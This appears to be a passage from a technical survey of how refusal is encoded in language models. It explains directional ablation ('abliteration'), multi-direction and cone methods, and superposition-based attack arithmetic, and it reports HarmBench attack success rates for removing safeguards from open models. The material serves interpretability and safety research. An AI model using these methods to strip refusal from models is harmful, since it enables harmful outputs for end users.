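Later work confirmed that a vector can control a large amount of text, but did not confirm that its dimension alone determines how much. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed a single adjustable vector in front of a text and tuned it until the model could reproduce the text. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for up to 1,568 tokens from books and 792 tokens of random words. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. But among models with about a billion parameters, it ranged from 128 to 512 tokens, even where the vectors had the same theoretical capacity. In Fort's own results, one token's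 activations controlled three times as much text in Pythia-1.4B as in Phi-1, although the two models have activations of the same size.

*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that the earlier measure of success was too generous. Kuratov and colleagues had required the model to predict 99% of the tokens correctly when given the correct text before each one. When Tarasov and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B continue from its own output, such vectors reproduced only 40% of the tokens on average, because an early mistake disrupts everything after it. By lengthening the text one token at a time, they still reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens exactly.

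Their other results show that this kind of control differs from removing refusal. Equally good vectors for the same text were nearly perpendicular to each other, so there was no single special direction. With a vector in place, the model also did somewhat worse on multiple-choice questions, even when it could still read the original text, and it almost entirely lost the ability to answer questions in its own words. Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing the refusal direction had minimal effects on other abilities.

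Setting a model's activations freely can produce almost any text, so we should expect some change to them to end a refusal. It is more surprising that one simple change works across many harmful requests and leaves the rest of the model working, and the number of dimensions does not explain this.

A newer form of the hypothesis concerns the region of inputs that a network assigns to one class. Salvatore and colleagues found that this region extends in nearly every dimension of image space. They found the same in CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions. The region for a description such as "a photo of a bedroom" and the region for a string of random letters each extended in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. For language, they only conjecture that exponentially many gibberish prompts probably lead to any given next token.

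### How overlapping features could create sensitivity

Another hypothesis starts from linear representation, so it could supply the missing connection between the premises about sensitivity and the premise about a refusal direction. If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, some feature directions must overlap. Changing one feature then also changes what later layers read for the features that overlap with it.

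The smallest useful example has three features in two dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review of the field, place the three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

If the features have strengths $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, the activation is $h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3$. A later layer that reads feature 1 by taking the component along $w_1$ gets

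$$w_1^\top h = f_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} f_2 - \tfrac{1}{2} f_3.$$

Raising feature 2 by 1 therefore lowers the reading of feature 1 by a half, although feature 1 itself has not changed. If features rarely occur together, this does no harm on most inputs. When only feature 2 is present, the readings of features 1 and 3 are negative, and a ReLU turns them into zero. But if all three features are equally strong, their vectors cancel, and later layers cannot distinguish the result from an activation with no features.

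An attacker can exploit such combinations. Suppose feature 1 stands for "this request is harmful" and has a strength of 1, the model refuses when the reading is above 0.7, and the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.2. Lowering feature 1 alone brings the reading to 0.8, so the model still refuses. If the attacker also raises features 2 and 3 by 0.2, each change lowers the reading by another 0.1. The reading falls to 0.6, and the model no longer refuses.

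The effect grows with the number of features. If 200 other features each overlap with the target by 0.05, changing each of them by 0.2 in the right direction moves the reading by 200 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 2, ten times as much as changing the target feature alone by 0.2. This is the sum from the 2014 argument, with overlaps in place of pixel weights. Stevinson and colleagues say their account refines that argument. In their account, linearity lets an attacker find the sensitive directions with gradients, but the arrangement of the features determines which directions those are.

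### Experiments on overlap

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in a small network that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. Such a network stores more features, with more overlap, when features occur more rarely, so the researchers could control the overlap through the training data. They limited the size of each attack to 10% of the average length of an input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip when the network arranged features in opposite pairs. Conversely, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

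Stevinson and colleagues predicted the specific changes an attack would make to the input. Every input number in their task counts as evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. This let the researchers recompute the right answer after each attack and count only real mistakes. They trained linear networks with fewer dimensions than classes. They used the overlaps to calculate the most effective small change for turning one answer into another, and then ran a standard gradient attack. The attack's changes had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

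When the network had one dimension per class, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Overlap also affected whether attacks transferred from one network to another. When the training data pushed separate networks into the same arrangement of features, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the arrangements were free to differ.

This is good evidence that overlap can cause vulnerability, which is all Stevinson and colleagues claim. The task leaves out other possible causes, such as faint patterns that predict the class. Their results on real images are weaker. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output and checked whether the overlap between two class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten,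 one for each class. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers usually have far more than ten dimensions at that point and are still easy to fool, so overlap between class directions is unlikely to be the main cause of their vulnerability.

Shi and colleagues object that the evidence from deep networks is correlational and that researchers used the class directions of the output layer as the features. They used those directions because they can be read directly from the weights. Features in the middle of a network, where a refusal direction would be, are harder to identify.

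Measurements of overlap in these middle layers also conflict. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to break activations down into a few active features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust image classifiers more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less overlap. But Bereska and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features in another way and found that it can rise as robustness improves. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change the overlap in a real network and see whether robustness changed too.

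None of these experiments used a language model. Directions must overlap in at least one part of such models, because the output layer of Llama 3 8B has more than 128,000 token directions and its activations have only 4,096 dimensions. These results don't show whether attacks on refusal exploit overlap.

### Small pushes and outright removal

Overlap matters most to an attacker who cannot set activations directly. In the example with three features, the combined attack changed the activation from $w_1$ to $0.6\,w_1$. An attacker with the weights could get the same result by subtracting $0.4\,w_1$ from the activation, without using the other features. An attacker limited to prompts cannot do that subtraction, but might find words that raise features 2 and 3. Superposition is therefore a possible mechanism for attacks by prompt.

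Directional ablation, the edit that Arditi and colleagues used, subtracts an activation's whole component along the refusal direction, so the edit can be large. In the earlier example, removing the component of (2, 1) along (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), and the edit is 89% as long as the original activation. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, the component along a random direction is typically only about 2% of the activation's length, but the component along a direction that the model uses heavily can be much larger. The edit may therefore be far outside the range where a linear approximation holds, so its success is not evidence that the model responds linearly to small changes.

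Overlap does affect how much damage removal causes. If another feature's direction overlaps with the removed one by $c$, that feature's reading falls from 1 to $1 - c^2$. In the example with three features, $c$ is −0.5 and the other features lose a quarter of their strength. With an overlap of 0.05, the loss is only 0.25%. Removal weakens each other feature by only the square of its overlap, whereas small pushes add up in proportion to the overlaps themselves. A model could therefore be vulnerable to many small combined pushes and still work almost normally after losing a whole direction. This would fit the minimal side effects that Arditi and colleagues reported, if the refusal direction overlaps only slightly with the features that other tasks need.

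## How was refusal traced to a single direction?

Arditi and colleagues first searched for the parts of a model that produce refusals, such as individual neurons and attention heads. According to their April 2024 preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they found a rough outline of the mechanism but learned little from it. They then asked what the residual stream contains when a model is about to refuse.

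They now hypothesized that many kinds of harmful requests produce the same intermediate feature, and that the model refuses once this feature is in the residual stream. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

### Finding the direction

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Some developers had trained their models to refuse by imitating example responses and others by preference optimization, so the result does not depend on one training method.

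The researchers gave each model 128 harmful prompts and 128 harmless ones and recorded its activations at the tokens just after the request. Chat models receive a few fixed tokens there that mark the end of the user's turn. By that point the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its answer. If $\mu$ is the average activation on the harmful prompts at a given layer and token, and $\nu$ is the average on the harmless ones, the difference in means and its direction are

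$$r = \mu - \nu, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

Averaging cancels much of the variation in topic and wording and leaves whatever consistently separates the two groups. But any two groups of prompts, even recipes and poems, have a difference in means that yields a direction. Evidence about how a model refuses therefore has to come from changing activations along $\hat{r}$, not from obtaining it.

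Each combination of layer and token gives a candidate direction. The researchers tried the candidates on separate validation prompts and kept the one whose removal best prevented refusals. It also had to be able to induce refusals, and removing it had to leave the model's behaviour on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. The best of many candidates usually performs better on the prompts used to select it than on others, so the main tests needed new prompts. The harmful prompts were 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set with ten categories of harm, including fraud, malware and privacy violations.

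### Removing it and adding it

To remove the direction from an activation $x$, they subtracted the activation's component along it:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}(\hat{r}^\top x).$$

Multiplying the number $\hat{r}^\top x$ by the refusal direction $\hat{r}$ gives the part of the activation $x$ that lies along that direction. The researchers removed this part at every layer and every token so that no later layer could restore it. Permanently editing the weights can achieve the same result.

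To add the direction, they used $x' = x + r$ only at the layer that $r$ came from. Here $r$ keeps its original length, so the shift is as large as the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts.

Two checks scored the answers. The first looked for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". The second used another model, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether the answer was unsafe, because an answer without a refusal phrase may still be harmless or meaningless.

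Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests and often give unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. In the preview's examples, Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning because doing so "would be unethical and potentially harmful", and it warned that gamification had no place in education.

Removing the direction tests whether refusal needs it, and adding the direction tests whether it is enough to produce refusal. Either test can mislead by itself. Removal could end refusals just by ruining the model's ability to write, and adding the direction strongly might cause refusals through a route that the model never uses on ordinary prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives an example in which the two kinds of test disagree about a small circuit that responds to the words "Nobel Peace". Disrupting one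 part at a time shows that three parts are necessary, but restoring one part at a time shows that only one of them is sufficient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that strong evidence requires the effect to carry over to new examples, which the JailbreakBench requests tested.

Adding any large vector to a model's activations might also disturb it enough to make it refuse. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) checked this for a related behaviour, in which Gemma 2 2B declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. Adding the refusal direction turned 30% of the model's wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3–7% for random vectors of the same length. When the added vectors were three times as long, the rates were 40% for the refusal direction and up to 20% for random vectors. So the direction matters,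 but the test becomes less informative as the added vector gets longer.

### Zero is not the harmless average

Suppose that activations have only three numbers, and that they average (4, 1, 0) on harmful prompts and (1, 1, 0) on harmless ones. The difference in means is $r = (3, 0, 0)$, so the direction is $\hat{r} = (1, 0, 0)$. A new harmful request produces the activation (4.5, 0.7, 0.2). Its component along $\hat{r}$ is 4.5, and removal gives

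$$x' = (4.5,\ 0.7,\ 0.2) - 4.5 \times (1,\ 0,\ 0) = (0,\ 0.7,\ 0.2).$$

The other two numbers, which might carry the topic or the language of the request, stay the same.

Removal sets the first number to 0, below its harmless average of 1, so it also shifts activations on harmless prompts by 1 on average. That may do little damage. But suppose the averages were (14, 1, 0) on harmful prompts and (11, 1, 0) on harmless ones. The difference in means would still be (3, 0, 0), but removal would move a typical harmless activation by 11, almost four times the gap between the two groups. The later layers may never have received such an activation in training.

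Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that this is a general flaw in treating zero as the absence of a feature. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. On their account, one should measure the strength of refusal from a reference point, and they use the harmless average $\nu$. Their edit removes the component, restores the harmless level and then adds a chosen amount $\alpha$ of the difference in means:

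$$x' = x - \hat{r}(\hat{r}^\top x) + \hat{r}(\hat{r}^\top \nu) + \alpha r.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the activation in the example becomes (1, 0.7, 0.2), and with $\alpha = 1$ it becomes (4, 0.7, 0.2). The first number depends only on $\alpha$, not on the prompt. Adding $r$ gives less control because it would raise the first number to 7.5 for this harmful request but only to 4 for an average harmless one.

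They tested the edit on ten models. The correction mattered most for a version of RWKV v5, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Plain removal made it produce meaningless characters, but with the correction it wrote coherent text. They found from the activations that removal was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. On Llama 3 8B, the corrected edit made the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts nearly equal, but only for values of $\alpha$ somewhat below 0 or above 1. They suggest that the direction may be slightly wrong, or that removal may not erase all the information about refusal.

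In the affine account, refusal still lies along a single direction but is measured from a different zero point. Whether plain removal works therefore depends partly on how close the harmless average along that direction is to zero. In the transformers that Arditi and colleagues tested, it was evidently close enough.

### How much refusal it removed, and at what cost

Arditi and colleagues ran a stricter test with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests with a classifier that checks whether an answer provides the requested content. They tested each model with and without its default system prompt, the text a developer puts before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. Without any attack, the Llama 2 models answered almost none of these requests and the Qwen models answered fewer than a tenth.

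| Model after removal | Attack success with default system prompt | Attack success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, while Qwen's only tells it to be a helpful assistant. A likely explanation for the gap is that the edited Llama 2 models still follow written instructions, including instructions to decline. If so, removing the direction would stop a model from refusing by default, but not from refusing when instructed to.

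This offers little protection in practice, because whoever edits the model also chooses the system prompt. The right-hand column is the relevant one for such an attacker, and a fifth to two fifths of the attempts there still failed.

The intervention had little effect on the models' other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU (exam questions), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems) changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, and some rose. Of all 13 models, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B changed on such tests by more than chance could explain.

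Unlike scores on the other benchmarks, TruthfulQA scores fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest models. TruthfulQA questions cover misconceptions, conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. The drop may therefore come from the loss of refusal itself rather than from wider damage to the model.

Tarasov and colleagues showed that multiple-choice tests can miss serious harm to a model. GSM8K is more reassuring because a model has to write out its working. But each word problem takes only a few lines, so the scores don't show how an edited model would do on a long task.

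### Does the direction mean "harm"?

The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of removing or adding the direction. In the preview, the researchers said they made no claim about what it represents, which might be "harm", "danger" or something with no simple interpretation. Because the models refused most of the harmful prompts and answered most of the harmless ones, the difference in means mixes the harmfulness of a request with the decision to refuse it.

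Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by including harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Activations grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the request, so an accepted harmful request was close to the refused harmful ones. They grouped by whether the model was about to refuse at the last of the fixed tokens after the request, where the same accepted harmful request was close to the accepted harmless ones.

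Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from two different token positions, and found that adding either to a harmless request made the model refuse. Because this test couldn't distinguish the two directions, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes. When they added the refusal direction, the model generally still answered no, even though the same addition made it refuse the request. They also found that harmfulness directions may differ between kinds of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. Arditi and colleagues took their directions from the tokens after the request, so the direction they removed was probably closer to the decision to refuse than to the judgment that the request was harmful.

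*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) also reports a separation between refusal and harm. In a multilingual model, the change in activations that accompanies refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10.

Models also refuse when a question is harmless but unanswerable. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four prompts with matching topics and wording. One prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and another for the number of a real person whose privacy is at stake. The other two were similar requests that a model should answer. Subtracting the answerable version from the refused one in each pair and averaging the results gave one direction for each type of refusal. In six models, the two directions had a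 cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. This much overlap would be surprising if the refusal direction simply meant "harm". Their shared component raised the probability of words such as "sorry" and "regret".

The overlap was partial. A classifier trained on safety refusals classified 80–86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58–63% of the safety cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Adding either direction generally increased refusals, strongly in one Llama model and only slightly in one Gemma model.

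If the direction carries the decision to refuse, a model should still be able to tell right from wrong without it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found this in OLMo-3-7B. Removing the direction lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero, while the model's score for moral judgment barely changed (0.73 versus 0.75). This was an easy case for removal because the refusal rate was already low.

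The origin of the direction is less clear. Arditi and colleagues found that it already separated harmful from harmless prompts in the models' untuned versions, which suggests that refusal training used an existing feature. Reblitz-Richardson compared a direction extracted from the untuned OLMo-3 with the one after training and found a cosine similarity of only 0.155, about twice the level expected by chance but far from a match. Both findings can be true, because a direction can separate two groups of prompts without being the main difference between them.

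### Other routes and other explanations

One direction was enough to remove most refusals in these experiments, but despite the word "single" in the paper's title, it may not be the only one that would work. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a mathematical reason. Adding a small vector $v$ changes the output of the later layers by approximately $Jv$, where $J$ is a matrix of slopes. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some other small vector $v_0$, adding $v + v_0$ has about the same effect as adding $v$. A model with thousands of dimensions can have many such vectors $v_0$.

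The removal test can rule out some directions that the addition test cannot. Suppose that refusal in the three-number example depends only on the first number. Adding (3, 5, 0) to the harmless average gives (4, 6, 0), which triggers refusal just as well as adding (3, 0, 0). But removing the direction of (3, 5, 0) from the harmful activation (4.5, 0.7, 0.2) gives (3, −1.8, 0.2). The first number is still closer to its harmful average than to its harmless one, so the model would probably still refuse.

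Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on five traits, including formality and politeness, but not on refusal. In two models, vectors from two extraction methods often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet their effects on the text differed little. Two vectors that both did almost nothing would give the same result, so this supports the argument less than it seems to. But later experiments on refusal itself have found more directions that control it. The Llama 2 results with a system prompt also suggest that instructions can produce refusals through a mechanism that removing the refusal direction leaves mostly intact.

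The experiments support the view that one direction carries much of the decision to refuse, which is a form of linear representation. They don't show local linearity, which would mean that the model responds linearly to changes along that direction. A model that switched abruptly from answering to refusing at some threshold would also pass both tests.

Access to the model's internals also explains much of the attack's success, since Arditi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could remove refusal too. Isolating the direction's contribution would require comparing models that attackers can edit equally freely, some with a refusal direction and some without, and measuring how much harder it is to remove refusal without one.

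The existing evidence suggests that the direction makes the attack easier. A single vector, calculated from 256 prompts without any training, works on new requests and leaves most of the model's other abilities intact. In a later comment on the April 2024 preview, a supervisor of the project recalled thinking that publication would make little difference, since anyone who wanted a model without safeguards could already fine-tune one. The supervisor had underestimated the demand. About 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face now have names that mark them as products of an adapted version of the technique. It probably became popular because it is easier and cheaper than fine-tuning and because other people wrote good software for it. But the supervisor thought that open models without safeguards would have been available either way.

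## Is refusal one direction, several, or not linear at all?

A difference in means gives only one direction for each layer and token, so Arditi and colleagues could not tell from it whether very different directions would work as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues instead searched for directions by their effects. They started from a random direction and used gradients to adjust it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

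In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, these directions removed refusals about as well as the difference in means and did less damage. Qwen 2.5 14B scored 70.8% on TruthfulQA before editing, 63.3% without its difference-in-means direction and 67.9% without the direction found by the search. Across seven models, the drop in TruthfulQA score was on average 40% smaller with the search. The difference in means therefore seems to include some components that are not needed for refusal.

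### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for several perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at once, and required every positive mixture of them to control refusal too. These mixtures form a concept cone:

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0 \text{ and not all zero}.$$

The weights cannot be negative because subtracting one refusal direction from another could cancel their effects. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although more of the directions in a cone worked badly as its dimension rose. Larger Qwen 2.5 models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones, perhaps because longer activation vectors have room for more distinct directions.

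A model can have a cone of infinitely many refusal directions even if it bases its refusals on one weighted sum. Suppose that a model refuses whenever $a + b$ is greater than 1.5, and that the activations $(a, b)$ are (1, 1) for harmful requests and (0, 0) for harmless ones. Setting either number to zero for a harmful request leaves a sum of 1, so the model stops refusing. Removing any direction that is a positive mixture of the two leaves a sum of 1 or less. Adding 2 to either number makes the model refuse a harmless request. The two perpendicular directions therefore each control refusal, as does every direction between them, although the model uses only the sum.

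The dimension of such a cone depends on how far harmful requests are above the threshold. If losing a fifth of the sum is enough to end a refusal, five perpendicular directions can each end it by removing a fifth. This is only one possible explanation for the cones, but it would also explain why directions work less well in cones of higher dimension.

### When are two directions independent?

If two directions $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, removing $v$ from an activation does not change the component along $r$:

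$$r^\top (x - v\,v^\top x) = r^\top x.$$

This is guaranteed only at the layer where the removal happens. Later layers work from the altered activation, and what they add may have a different component along $r$. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this when they searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means. Removing either direction made the other weaker in later layers.

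They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the other equally strong at every layer $l$:

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, r) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-v}, r) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x^{(l)}, v) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-r}, v).$$

Here $x^{(l)}_{-v}$ is the activation at layer $l$ with $v$ removed throughout the model, and cos is cosine similarity. In practice, the researchers penalized differences between the two sides of each equation, so the directions they found are only approximately independent.

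They found several such directions, and removing any one of them ended more refusals than removing a random direction. Each new direction was less effective than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference in means. Removing difference-in-means directions from several layers together brought no improvement.

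Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. That may be right, but they judge independence by whether the directions affect each other, and two independent directions can still contribute to the same decision. In the example above, $a$ and $b$ are independent inputs to one sum, and removing both lowers the sum further than removing one. They also used the same example answers to search for every direction, which they say may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

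### One large direction and several small ones

Directions can also differ in what they contribute to refusal. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusal training. They then found the affine function that best predicted the model's activations after fine-tuning from those before, and split the change into perpendicular directions in order of size.

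When the model was fine-tuned by imitation, one direction accounted for nearly all of the resulting change in the first ten layers. More directions mattered in the middle layers, with a peak around layer 20 of 32. In later layers, the largest, or dominant, direction predicted well whether the model would refuse. Removing it eliminated the ability to refuse that the model had gained from fine-tuning.

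The secondary directions responded to the form of a request more than to its harmfulness. One responded to words that set up a fictional or hypothetical scene and weakened the dominant direction in a later layer. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks, and strengthened the dominant direction. After the researchers removed a third, the model stopped refusing one family of jailbreaks but still refused others. Suppressing most of the secondary directions reduced refusals even when the researchers left the dominant one alone.

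In this model, the dominant direction represents the decision to refuse, and the secondary directions influence it. The method finds only what fine-tuning changed, so it can miss features the model already had, such as the ability to recognize toxic text. The training data consisted largely of jailbreaks, which may help explain why the model learned directions for particular jailbreak styles. Ordinary refusal training might produce different directions.

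### Does removing more directions work better?

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026), in *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, object to requiring refusal directions to be perpendicular. They suspect that refusal consists of many closely related directions, and that a search for perpendicular ones would miss most of them. They used a self-organizing map, a grid of points that spreads out over a cloud of data while neighbouring points stay close together. They spread 16 points over the activations on harmful prompts and subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts from each, which gave 16 directions. With a single point, the method reduces to the difference in means.

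They then looked for the combination of two to seven directions whose removal worked best on validation prompts. The table gives attack success on HarmBench with each model's default system prompt.

| Model | Difference in means | One direction from gradient search | Two map directions | Best result with two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 1.3% | 7.5% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.1% | 32.1% | 82.4% | 88.1% |
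| Qwen 7B | 81.1% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 45.9% | 75.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 88.1% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 93.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.0% | 76.1% | 89.3% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9% | 91.8% | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B with an added defence | 5.0% | 1.3% | 16.4% | 25.8% |

Removing several directions always worked best, but the number of directions is not the only possible reason. In Gemma 2 9B, a better choice of one direction accounts for almost all of the improvement. The combinations also benefited from a long search for the ones that worked best. The evidence for a second direction is stronger in Llama 3 8B, where even gradient search found no single direction that came close to the best pair.

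The Llama 2 7B result depends on the system prompt. Without that prompt, removing one direction was enough to stop the model from refusing most requests. The additional directions may therefore matter mostly when the model refuses because of written instructions.

In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), Winninger tested newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The method trains a flexible classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless activations, then finds the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. This takes seconds on a laptop, while the search for cones takes hours. Removing one, three and five directions gave attack success rates of 52%, 83% and 92% in Qwen 3 4B, 20%, 62% and 73% in Qwen 3 8B, and 6%, 17% and 19% in Qwen 3 14B. In the two larger models, removing the difference in means gave rates of 7% and 6%,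 and removing up to ten random directions had no effect.

Winninger suggests that larger models may spread refusal over more directions. But the method may just work less well on them, since the 14B model kept most of its refusals and still lost some of its MMLU score, which Winninger could not explain.

Adding the directions had different effects from removing them. Only the first of the five clearly made Qwen 3 8B refuse harmless requests. The second caused some refusals but soon made the model write nonsense, and the others did little or nothing. Winninger could not tell whether this came from an implementation mistake or from the real structure of refusal.

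### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate difference in means for each of eleven kinds of refusal. These covered unsafe content such as crime and hate speech, but also incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

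The directions were clearly different. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were almost perpendicular. Directions for unsafe content resembled one another more than they resembled directions for incomplete or impossible requests.

Yet adding any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. As the researchers added more of a direction, the models refused more of the requests they should refuse and more of those they should answer. At the strength reported for Gemma, all eleven directions made it refuse at least 92% of each group. The results at lower strengths are more informative, because differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses almost everything. At those lower strengths, the directions for incomplete and impossible requests took effect slightly more gradually, but the trade-off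 between refusal and over-refusal was still much the same.

The directions differed mainly in how they made the models refuse. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human. The direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and the directions for unsafe content produced warnings about harm or illegality.

Removal gave more mixed results. On a test set covering many kinds of refusal, removing the direction for one kind ended fewer than a quarter of refusals in most cases. Removing a single direction from a mixture of all eleven kinds ended 87% in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. Joad and colleagues also report that refusals of unsafe requests collapsed when they removed a general safety direction, which is hard to reconcile with the result on the mixed test set, where removing the same direction ended under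 2% of Gemma's refusals.

To explain why such different directions had similar effects, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to break the activations down into features. For each kind of refusal, they picked the features that were active much more often when the model correctly refused than when it correctly answered. A small set of features recurred across the eleven kinds of refusal, while a larger set appeared in only one or a few. The recurring features included ones for harmful requests, illicit content and disinformation. The less widely shared features included ones for legal disclaimers and for short replies such as "I don't understand". Adding just ten of the features for one kind of refusal raised both refusal and over-refusal, while adding random features had much weaker effects.

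A simple model of this shared core reproduces most of the results. Suppose that refusals of kind $i$ shift the activation by

$$d_i = c + t_i,$$

where $c$ is the core and $t_i$ is specific to that kind, and suppose that all these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Any two of the eleven shifts then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the observed range. Adding any of them raises the core by the same amount, so refusals become equally common, while $t_i$ affects the wording.

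Ablating $d_1$ removes the whole core from refusals of kind 1 but only half of it from the others, so it transfers poorly to them. Averaging the eleven shifts keeps the core and mostly cancels the parts specific to each kind, so ablating that average removes the whole core from every kind. The eleven directions can therefore differ even if one shared direction controls whether the model refuses.

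### Three ways to count

Much of the disagreement comes from using one number for three quantities: how many directions it takes to describe refusal, to make a model refuse, and to stop it from refusing. These can all differ. Suppose an activation is $(a, b, c)$ and the model refuses when $a$ or $b$ is greater than 1. Requests about weapons have $a = 3$ and $b = 0$, requests about fraud have $a = 0$ and $b = 3$, and harmless requests have $a = b = 0$. The value of $c$ varies around zero and affects only the wording of a refusal.

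- Describing the refused requests takes three directions, because all three numbers vary.
- Making the model refuse takes one direction, because adding 3 to $a$ is enough for any request.
- Abolishing refusal takes two directions. If someone removes only $a$, the model still refuses requests about fraud. The difference in means points equally along $a$ and $b$, and removing it leaves each harmful request with a value of 1.5 in its original number, which is still above the threshold.

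Pan and colleagues' count of the directions that changed in each layer is descriptive, as is the count in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), which found that accounting for 80% of the variation in activations takes substantially more directions for wrongly refused harmless requests than for harmful ones. Labunets uses stable rank, a related measure of how many directions a set of vectors effectively fills. We can't tell from any of these numbers how many directions an attacker has to remove. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) makes the same point about this research as a whole. ("Abliteration" is the popular name for removing the refusal direction from a model.) An informal experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, *single direction vs low rank refusal in small llms*, also found that descriptive measurements didn't match the effects of interventions. The refusal directions of the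 middle and late layers were very similar to one another, but interventions had the most effect in earlier layers.

In nearly every experiment, one direction has been enough to make a model refuse. Cones show that there are many such directions to choose from, not that many are needed. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* looks for the smallest set of directions that can reliably both cause and suppress refusal. For refusals that come from safety training, it finds that one direction is enough, and that several distinct directions each give comparable control.

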